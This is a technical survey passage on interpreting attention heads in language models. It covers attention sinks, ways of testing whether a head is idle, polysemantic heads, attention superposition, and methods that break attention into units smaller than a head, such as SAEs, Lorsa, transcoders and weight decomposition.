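Sinks received 60% of all attention in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, so it matters whether heads write nothing when they attend to one. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that only some do in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In one group of heads, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the normal length. In another, its length was normal, and the head added almost the same vector at every position, a behavior they call broadcasting.

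The attention maps of the two groups can look the same, but setting the sink's value to zero confirmed that the groups differ. This changed the model's final representations little in the first group but substantially in the second.

They also derived a limit on how large the value can be if the head is really abstaining. If a head gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the sink, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than

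(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than 0.1, and no other token's value vector is longer than 10. The sink's value vector can then be at most about 0.63 long. If its length were 5, the head could not be abstaining.

The same problem seems to occur in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Pythia models and ranked them by how much ablation changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, attended to the first token from every position. The paper excluded them to focus on heads with interpretable patterns. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a survey that does the same will leave out heads that affect the output.

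### Idle on Wikipedia, active on GitHub

A head can also be idle on one kind of text and active on another. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in head L16H25 of Llama 2-7B. The head attended almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles, but on code from GitHub its attention spread over other tokens in varied patterns. When they set its output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on the code but hardly changed on the articles.

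Anyone who had tested this head only on Wikipedia would have concluded from both the attention map and the ablation that it was idle. Guo and colleagues chose it because the condition that activates it is easy to see. They found many other heads that depend on context, and some may respond to subtler differences than that between prose and code. A claim that a head is idle therefore applies only to the kinds of text researchers have tried.

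### Measuring the output as well as the attention

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared several definitions of an inactive head in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They used six basic scores:

| What the score measures | A head may be inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | It is high |
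| Entropy of the attention weights | It is low, so attention falls on few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | It is short |
| Average length of all value vectors | It is short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | It is short |
| Average length of the head's output | It is short |

They also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 scores in total. This matters because typical vector lengths vary between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

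To test a score, they ran the models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. On each run, they set the output of every head whose score passed a chosen threshold to zero. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Using attention to the first token | Using the best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
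| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models. It can identify heads that attend to several tokens with small values, which a test for first-token sinks would miss. Its threshold was also more stable across benchmarks. The threshold needed to select 15% of the heads in one OLMo model ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 across three benchmarks for first-token attention, but only from 0.44 to 0.47 for relative output length.

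Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads afresh on every run, so a head they removed on one question may have stayed in place on the next. The 12% figure therefore does not mean that an eighth of a model's heads are permanently idle. It also uses whichever score worked best for each model, and a score fixed in advance would do somewhat worse. They measured each head's output before multiplying it by W_O, which can make the head's contribution to the residual stream larger or smaller.

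### Why a removable head may still be working

The idea that models have more heads than they need dates from 2019, when Voita and colleagues used trainable gates to choose which heads to prune from their translation encoder. Michel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year by ranking heads with importance scores. Neither study showed that the removed heads had been idle.

More recent pruning results depend heavily on the measure of success. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attended most to the beginning-of-text token. Removing any one such head barely changed accuracy on MMLU. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Perplexity expresses a model's average uncertainty about the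 next token as a number of equally likely choices, so the pruned model was much worse at predicting text.

Gemma-3-12B's perplexity rose less at the same ratio, from 10.2 to 13.6. Sok and colleagues selected the heads by their attention on MMLU exam questions, so some may have been dormant on those questions but active on encyclopedia articles, the reverse of L16H25's pattern.

Removing heads one at a time can also hide a job that several of them share. Xu tested four heads in the first layer of a model on a task that the full model got right 84.3% of the time:

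| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| L0H3 | 83.1% |
| L0H6 | 80.7% |
| L0H14 | 77.2% |
| L0H15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 84.7% |

The losses from removing each head separately add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing all four together caused a loss of 69.2. The heads must therefore compensate for one another to some extent. L0H3 looks nearly idle when removed by itself, but these results don't show how much it contributes to the joint effect. Xu would need to compare removing the other three heads with removing all four.

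The four control heads were not idle. Removing them did not hurt performance on the task, but it raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.80, almost as much as removing the four candidate heads did.

Even heads with a well-understood role can appear unnecessary. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models and measured how much of the benefit from repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in the most affected model. Other induction heads can do the same job, and later components can compensate for the missing heads, which is called self-repair.

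### Comparing a head with its own average

Once it is clear that a head affects the output, researchers need to know whether it responds to the particular text or applies much the same rule everywhere. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide a baseline for this, which they call a mean field. It predicts a head's output from its average behaviour towards each pair of tokens:

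1. On a large body of text, record W(s, t), the average attention that the head gives from token s to token t when t is present. Also record μ(t), the average value vector the head reads at t.
2. For a new text, look up W(s, t) for the tokens present and rescale these averages so they sum to one. Call the results Â(s, t).
3. Predict the head's output as ẑ = Σₜ Â(s, t) μ(t).

The deviation is 1 − cos(z, ẑ), where z is the head's actual output. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

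Suppose the current token is "was" and the head can attend only to "October" and "rain". From "was", its average attention is 0.3 to "October" and 0.1 to "rain", which we rescale to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1. If the tokens' average values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the predicted output is (0.75, 0.25). If the head instead gives 0.9 of its attention to "rain", its output is (0.1, 0.9), and the deviation is 0.58.

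The prediction does not depend on the order of the earlier tokens. Replacing every head with its prediction therefore shows how much the model relies on word order and other details of the context. Adler and colleagues did this at 19 points in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced the heads only at the 1,000 most common tokens, which cover 65% of positions.

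For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement barely raised the loss, even though the models' loss had already fallen by more than 3 nats (natural-log units). In all three models, the increase began to grow around step 128 and grew sharply from steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. After that, the loss with the replacement stayed similar across the three sizes, while the loss without it was lower in the larger models. Adler and colleagues conclude that larger models perform better because they make more use of context.

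The baseline works early in training because the heads have barely begun to choose between tokens, so the early match does not mean that they have learned a useful average pattern. At the start, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between tokens, as it would with random weights. By the end, it varied by a factor of more than 20.

### What the deviation ranking finds

Adler and colleagues then ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by deviation on ordinary text. For this ranking, they averaged each head's output over all contexts for a given token before comparing it with the prediction. The top 20 contained:

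- three induction heads
- five name movers or backup name movers
- five heads that carry information about position
- four "content movers", whose roles they could describe only tentatively
- three heads that they could not characterise with confidence.

The ranking recovered the known roles of the eight heads in the first two groups without using any task. The content movers are new candidates for explanation. One of them, L9H8, appears to move the topic of a document, since the topic could be read from its output in all eight of the strongest examples. But eight examples chosen for their strength provide little evidence of what the head usually does.

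Three of the five position heads attend to the beginning-of-text token, so a test based on attention would class them as sinks, even though most of the variation in their output for a given token concerns position. However, the deviation compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths, so a head that writes almost nothing could also rank highly. Interpreting the ranking therefore also requires the length of each head's output.

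A low rank does not mean that a head is idle either. Four duplicate-token heads and four previous-token heads ranked near the bottom, some of which supply information to the top-ranked induction heads and name movers. The baseline needs only the tokens to predict where a duplicate-token head attends. It ignores order, so it cannot predict where a previous-token head attends in any single text, but these errors cancel out in the average.

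The deviation can also be split into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values at the attended tokens. Attention accounts for more of the deviation in the induction heads, while the values account for more in the name movers. For an undescribed head, the larger part suggests whether to start by examining what the head attends to or what earlier layers have stored at those tokens.

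High deviation does not guarantee that a head causes the behaviour in question. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues chose ten heads by their deviation on a task and ten by the causal test for function vectors. They then added each set's function vector to prompts without examples. On antonyms, accuracy was 79% with the heads chosen by deviation and 57% with those chosen by the causal test. On capital cities, it was 1% and 91%, respectively.

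### The order of the checks

The cheapest measurements come first, and each result decides what to test next:

1. Run the model on several kinds of text, including prose, code and lists. Compare the length of the head's output with the average for its layer. If it is short on all of them, the head may be idle.
2. If the head attends mainly to a sink, measure the length of the sink's value vector, then set that value to zero. If the model's loss changes, the head is writing something useful through the sink.
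3. Ablate the head on the texts where its output was longest. Measure the loss on ordinary text as well as accuracy on a benchmark. If neither changes and the output is short, call the head idle on the texts tested.
4. If the output is long but ablation does little, ablate the head together with others that have similar attention or outputs. Joint damage that exceeds the sum of the separate effects points to shared work or self-repair.
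5. If the head matters, alone or jointly, calculate its deviation from the mean field. When the deviation is low, look for a simple rule about token identity or position. When it is high, examine the passages where the head departs most from its average. If no rule predicts its behaviour on new text, the head is unexplained.

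## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared between heads

A head can clearly matter to a model and still have no good one-line description. It may do several unrelated jobs, do only part of a job it shares with other heads, or do one job that depends on too many things to describe briefly.

The HeadVis study of Claude Haiku 3.5 (Luger and colleagues, May 2026) gives the best worked examples. One head does three separate jobs. Another seems to do a single job that the researchers could not define. A third follows a rule on test sentences, but that rule doesn't explain its behaviour on ordinary text.

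### From a metric to a tested guess

The case studies differ in detail, but together they use five steps:

1. Pick a head by a metric. The code that Luger and colleagues released computes scores for every head, such as induction, previous-token attention and entropy. Heads with extreme scores are often interpretable.
2. Read the head's attention patterns on the passages from a broad sample of text where it is most active, and guess what kinds of token it connects.
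3. Cluster its activations. Take the token pairs for which the head writes the most, collect its queries, keys and outputs, and plot each set along the few directions in which it varies most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Separate clusters suggest separate jobs.
4. Break individual attention scores down into pairs of features.
5. Write new prompts that test the guess.

Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because PCA can mislead. Two groups may look separate along directions that don't affect attention, or may differ only along directions that the plot leaves out.

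The fourth step uses a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied to the same model. A trained dictionary rewrites the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Before softmax, the attention score multiplies the stream at the current position by the stream at the earlier one, so it expands into a sum over pairs of features:

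score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction error

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of feature i at the current position, and bⱼ and wⱼ are the same for feature j at the earlier position. The part in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the two features. If it equals 0.5 for a pair with strengths 3 and 2, that pair adds 3 to the score.

Luger and colleagues' analysis of single token pairs explains one score at a time, but attention depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A head could attend to one kind of token if it is present, and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher scores. The analysis would miss this, and Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads do it.

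### Three jobs in one early head

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line and compare the count with the length of earlier lines. One early head attends from a newline to the previous newline, which helps the model compute the length of the line between them.

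The same head also joins split years and split words. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed three distinct clusters, one for each job. Few of the passages that Luger and colleagues browsed fell outside these three jobs, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They picked this head because its jobs separated cleanly, and the jobs of other heads may be harder to separate.

When the researchers tested the head's job with years by trying different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attributions had suggested that it would do so for every year from 1000 to 1999, because they paired a feature for the token "1" with features for three-digit endings, and the tokenizer splits all of those years this way. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed the limit, and neither explains it. The 13 years from 1987 to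 1999 are probably among the years that text mentions most.

A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether their combined output matches the original head's. Luger and colleagues propose this test but have not run it.

### Why a head has room for unrelated jobs

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A head can do several jobs without superposition, because its output is less restricted than a neuron's.

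A neuron in an MLP always writes the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites a neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text. Later layers can't distinguish the two from this neuron's output alone, so they also need the outputs of other neurons.

A head with 64 entries in its value vectors can write in up to 64 independent directions. Suppose that, along two of these directions, it writes (3, 0) when it joins a split year and (0, 2) when it joins a split word. A later component that reads only the first entry will respond to years and ignore words, even if no other head contributes. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works this way or whether its jobs are also spread over other heads. If it works alone, researchers can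 separate its jobs without analysing the rest of the layer.

Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs, which suggests that such heads are common.

### One broad job that nobody can state

Kamath and colleagues first identified the answer-selection head using a multiple-choice question that asked when World War II ended and offered the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A fairly small group of heads carried the label "B" from the correct option to the end of the prompt. These heads attended to the position of "1945" because a "correct answer" feature was active there, and the match was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by weakening the feature at option B and adding it at A or C. They caution that they name heads after their role in the prompt under study, and expect the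 same heads to do other things in other prompts.

On broad text, the queries, keys and outputs of the answer-selection head each formed one continuous cloud, so clustering did not reveal separate jobs. Luger and colleagues then examined the attributions for other text, including a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the head matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use it, and the OV circuit then copied the content.

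However, different features were active in each case. The query feature for multiple-choice answers, for example, never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore do one general job, or many narrow jobs that happen to have the same form.

To choose between these, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest were other markers of relevant content. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the head's own weights bring them together. The query side gave the same result. In the same check on the line-width head's job with years, the closest features were all about years.

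This favours a single general job, though Luger and colleagues looked at only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced themselves. The larger problem is that "relevant content" is too vague to test, because a reader can usually find some reason why strongly attended text was relevant. A useful description would let a reader predict, before seeing the attention pattern, which of several plausible passages the head will attend to.

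Some broad jobs can be described briefly. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend more strongly when two pieces of information agree, and "discordance heads", which attend more strongly when they conflict. The same heads helped the model check whether a banana is yellow and whether 18 + 5 = 23. "Attends when these two things match" covers both cases, although the researchers don't yet know what other properties the heads can check.

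### A rule that works best on written sentences

The same-set suppression head attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one passage it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which Jason Kidd is best known, which counts against the natural guess that it links a team to its players. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, though only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

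These examples suggested that the head attends to whatever does not belong. That guess led to the test with 185 lists of cities, in which the head picked out the foreign city 98% of the time.

They also found the cause in the QK circuit. They compared the head's query for each country with its keys for different cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, averaged −0.47 between a country's query and the keys for its own cities, and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity.

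The head therefore finds the foreign city by lowering the scores of the others. If the four cities that belong each score 2 less than the foreign one, softmax gives the foreign city 65% of the attention that goes to the five cities and each of the others about 9%, even though nothing has raised the foreign city's score.

The rule explains much less on ordinary text. Some of the passages that activate the head mention only places from the same region, so there is no mismatch. The rule better fits the passage about a trip to Zambia, where this head attended from "Ivory Coast", the country that did not belong, to Zambia-related information. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut the attention weight to 0.10, almost as low as with "Zambia" itself, as expected if the head responds to mismatches.

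Luger and colleagues also tried the other 51 African countries. The median attention weight was 0.27, higher than for Zambia or Lusaka but far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. A mismatch seems to increase the head's attention without determining how strong it is. The 98% figure therefore measures only how well the rule works on sentences designed to fit it.

### When one job needs many dimensions

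The simplest QK circuit has rank 1. It measures one direction in the query and one in the key, then multiplies the two results, and a short phrase can often describe it. Real heads combine many such pairs of directions, up to the number of dimensions in their query and key vectors.

Kamath and colleagues give an example with a rank of at least 2. The prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two separate matches lead the relevant heads to "Sue":

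| Feature at the second "Mary" | Match with "token after 'Mary'" | Match with "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | Weak | Strong |

A rank-1 circuit could not produce this table because it has only one query direction and one key direction. If both query features pointed along the query direction and both key features along the key direction, all four query-key combinations would contribute. The table also leaves out the heads' general tendency to attend to names.

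Luger and colleagues suspect that some heads are impossible to approximate well with rank-1 pieces. Most jobs might need a rank of only 2 to 6, and researchers have interpreted features in that range before, but some jobs might need nearly the full rank of a head. They suggest that the answer-selection head may do a single high-rank job.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported related difficulties in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update on preliminary work at Anthropic. They tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from rank-1 pairs of query and key features, but could not match the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They suspect that rank-1 pairs are unsuited to the task, but a problem with training could also explain the result.

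A high-rank head can still be easy to describe. An induction head that can copy any token needs an OV circuit with many dimensions, yet one sentence can describe what it does. A high-rank head is hard to describe when nobody can find the rule that connects its dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's QK circuit into interpretable low-rank parts, but researchers must know in advance which features to look for. The paper also warns that several parts may produce the same visible behaviour, such as attending to the same token, which would make them hard to tell apart.

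### Is any job hidden across several heads?

In attention superposition, several heads share a job that is not visible in any single head. Small artificial models illustrate how this could happen. In *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads must together read both important numbers in a sequence. One head attends to whichever of the two comes first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other uses the reverse order.

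| Important numbers present | First head attends to | Second head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

Either of two heads can read the number 3, depending on the other number, and the logic becomes clear only when an analyst looks at both heads together.

Attention superposition has been difficult to find in a real language model. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the researchers who first proposed the idea later decided that even their toy model was not quite an example of it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

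This standard excludes many cases of shared work. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that many heads each contribute part of the character count in line breaking. They also found that other heads, each sensitive to a different distance from the edge of the line, together estimate how much space is left. Neither case qualifies, because each head is interpretable by itself.

Jermyn and colleagues had earlier reported significant evidence of attention superposition. They trained a dictionary of 100,000 features for an 18-layer model and let each feature move information using its own mixture of a layer's heads. A version that limited each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error, and more of its features linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

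This comparison is weaker evidence than an identified example. A feature that can combine several attention patterns is more flexible than one tied to a single head, so it would probably fit better even if no job were hidden. Jermyn and colleagues called the comparison a moderate update towards the hypothesis. Jermyn also worked on the HeadVis study, which calls for a specific example.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* offers a count. It trains thousands of small attention units to replace each layer of Pythia 160M, then finds the fewest original heads that account for more than 90% of each unit:

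| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of units spread over multiple heads as about 25%, which matches the table only if "multiple" means three or more. A job spread over several heads is not necessarily hidden. For example, one unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, both recognisable induction heads.

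Another indirect sign comes from a small transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). All the heads in its second layer appeared to do the same job, each giving about 0.8 of its attention to the correct token on average. Making one head focus more sharply often lowered overall performance, although it should have helped if the heads worked independently. This suggests that the heads rely on one another's imperfect attention, though the paper presents the result as preliminary evidence.

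Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the closest case in a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They divided the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple parts that can extend across heads. In the layer they studied most closely, L1H1 is the clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. When they removed one part of the layer's query weights, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other part of the query weights had no noticeable effect.

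Almost every head in the layer shares this behaviour. Some attend to tokens a few positions back, while L1H4 attends much further back. These heads mostly seem to read different information from the residual stream, which may let the layer carry more information than one head could. Another pair of parts directs attention to punctuation and line breaks.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore have causal evidence of a job shared between heads. It does not clearly meet the HeadVis standard, because L1H1's role is visible without looking at the other heads. They also avoid calling this superposition, a term they reserve for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads. As of late 2026, no one appears to have confirmed an example of such superposition in a real language model.

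### Grounds for optimism

Luger and colleagues are still optimistic about interpreting attention. They found the line-width head without much searching and expect to find more like it. Researchers can use this head to test any method meant to separate a head's jobs, because they already know which three pieces the method should find. The answer-selection head is a similar target for work on high-rank jobs, although nobody yet knows the correct description.

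More researchers can now look for such examples because the interpretability website Neuronpedia has made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

The evidence for this optimism is strongest in early layers, where what a head is matching is often clear from the tokens. The two heads that Luger and colleagues could not fully describe are both in the middle layers, where features written by earlier heads matter more. The researchers also chose their examples because they were instructive, so the study gives no estimate of how many heads have several jobs, share one, or have one too complex to state.

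## Using smaller units than heads

Some researchers think that so many heads lack a good description because the head is the wrong unit. If a head does several jobs and shares some of them with neighbouring heads, it may be better to look for smaller pieces that each do one thing, even if the weights for a piece lie in several heads. Four methods look for such pieces. The pieces are usually easier to describe than heads, but there are far more of them, and some methods don't explain why the model attended where it did.

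| Method | What researchers train it to do | One unit | Source of the attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Reconstruct the combined output of a layer's heads | A direction in that output | The original heads |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | Predict an attention layer's output from its input | A small head that writes along one direction | New QK circuits, each shared by a group of units |
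| Multi-token transcoder | Predict a layer's output from its input | A feature that heads carry between positions | A mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Weight decomposition | Divide the model's own weights into parts, few of which matter at once | A simple piece of one weight matrix | The original weights, in pieces |

### Features in the attention output

Kissane and colleagues used attention-output SAEs to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A feature's decoder vector is its direction in the heads' combined output, and each head has its own slice of that vector. They compared the lengths of these slices to find each head's share of the feature.

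The shares are fixed, so they show which heads can write a feature but not which heads wrote it on a particular prompt. For that, the researchers use the SAE's encoder, which computes how active each feature is. The encoder vector also divides into slices, and the activation is a sum over heads (ignoring biases):

activation of feature i = Σₖ w(i, k) · z(k)

where z(k) is the output of head k and w(i, k) is the matching slice. If one head contributes 4, another 1.5 and the rest −0.5, the activation is 5, and the first head supplied most of it. The contribution of each head can be divided again among the tokens it attended to.

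To measure how well an SAE reconstructs a layer, Kissane and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the reconstruction and calculated

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss with the output set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, the SAE recovers 80%.

On this measure, the 2024 SAEs for GPT-2 small scored 76% to 99%, with an average of 3 to 21 features active at a time. In one layer of Gemma 2B, a larger model, the SAE recovered 75% with 90 active features. The researchers could interpret 66% of the features they sampled there, compared with 80% in GPT-2 small. The recovery figures would be lower against a stricter baseline than zeroing a whole layer.

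The 80% and the survey's finding that only about 10% of heads plausibly have a single job are based on different standards, so they aren't directly comparable. A feature passed if a person could see what its activating texts had in common, while a head passed only if ten such features had a common theme.

Kissane and colleagues checked one feature in a two-layer model more strictly. The feature was active when "board" had followed an earlier copy of the current token, as in "blackboard … black". They searched a million tokens for cases that fitted this rule but did not activate the feature, and found 68. In those cases "board" was not a sensible prediction, often because the text contained a stronger match for another token. Few descriptions of whole heads have passed a test like this.

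### Thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with small units that far outnumber the layer's heads. Like a head, each unit has an attention pattern, but its value at each token is a single number. The unit averages these numbers using its attention weights and writes the result along one fixed direction. If a unit gives 0.8 of its attention to a token with value 5 and 0.2 to a token with value 0, it writes 4 times its direction. At each position, Lorsa uses only the units with the largest results.

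| Per layer | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

The replacement left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. This rose to 12.4% when the researchers fixed the QK circuits to those of the original heads, so Lorsa seems to benefit from learning its own QK circuits.

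An example from Llama 3.1 8B shows what the smaller units can reveal. When the model reads "36+62=", six units bring information about the two numbers to the final position:

| Number | One unit responds to | Another responds to | A third responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | Last digit 2 |

It takes more than one unit to identify either number. The number 36 is the only one from 27 to 43 whose last digit fits both of the other units, and 62 is the only one from 55 to 63 that ends in 2. The published version also reports "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

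The researchers compared Lorsa units with SAE features in Pythia 160M by asking GPT-4o to describe each one and then use the description to predict its behaviour on other text. Lorsa did better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. They did not run the test on the original heads, so it doesn't show how much easier Lorsa units are to interpret than the heads they replace.

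Lorsa also keeps more of the original structure than you would expect from its number of units. Units share QK circuits in groups of 64 in Pythia 160M and 128 in Llama 3.1 8B, and according to the paper, each group closely resembles an ordinary head with only some of its value entries active. Performance fell sharply when the QK circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads, or when there were fewer circuits than heads. Most of the units were also inactive, so the method finds fewer pieces than the nominal count.

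### Features carried by several heads

A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. The usual kind works at one position at a time, so it can replace an MLP but not an attention layer. The multi-token transcoder of Jermyn and colleagues adds a step that moves features between positions:

1. An encoder computes which features are active at each earlier token.
2. Each feature has a list of weights, its head loadings, which mix the attention patterns of the original heads into one pattern for that feature. This pattern carries the feature to later positions.
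3. A decoder turns the features that arrive into a prediction of the layer's output.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 at "Sally" and loadings of 0.5 on each of two heads. If the heads give "Sally" 0.8 and 0.4 of their attention from the current token, the feature's own attention weight is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the feature reaches the current token with a strength of 5 × 0.6 = 3.

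One feature in Jermyn and colleagues' 18-layer model attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first break in a repeating pattern in code. Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single head's attention weights cannot do this because they are never negative. The researchers don't know what these features are for, so the features may reflect either real cooperation between heads or the freedom the method allows.

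Jermyn and colleagues compared the transcoder's features with SAE features that they moved through whichever single head carried each one most. The transcoder's features looked slightly cleaner. The transcoder shows both where a feature came from and where it arrived, and its head loadings stay the same across prompts. An attention-output SAE is easier to train because it needs only one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues measured reconstruction by squared error and the number of active features, so their results cannot be compared directly with the loss recovered by the SAEs.

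### Pieces of the weights

All three methods so far approximate what the attention layer computes. Bushnaq and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead divide the weights themselves. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Training encourages four properties:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
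- As few parts as possible matter at any one position.
- Switching off any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, leaves the model's predictions about the same.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third requirement ensures that the method counts parts as necessary even when their effects cancel out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. During training, the method searches for the combinations of removed parts that do the most damage.

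Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to all 24 attention and MLP matrices in their small model. The result had 9,972 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. The table gives the model's loss with different parts switched on, and how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
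| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary parts, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Small increases in loss correspond to large shares of training because a model improves slowly near the end. These figures cover the whole model, so they don't show how well the method works on attention alone.

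The decomposition is also weak against a long search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such search, but this leaves open how much robustness is enough.

In the second layer, the attention weights have 15 query parts, 48 key parts, 226 value parts and 97 output parts in use. Each query part can interact with each key part, which gives 720 pairs. In any head, a pair's effect on the attention score depends on how active the two parts are and how well their slices for that head match. The effect also varies with the distance between tokens. For example, the pair behind the layer's previous-token behaviour favours recent tokens in almost every head.

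Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". The pair acts mainly through L1H3, with a small effect in L1H5 and almost none elsewhere, so a part may still belong largely to one head. It often attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Luger and colleagues' tool could have shown the same attention pattern, but the decomposition also identifies the weights that produce it.

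### Why the model attended there

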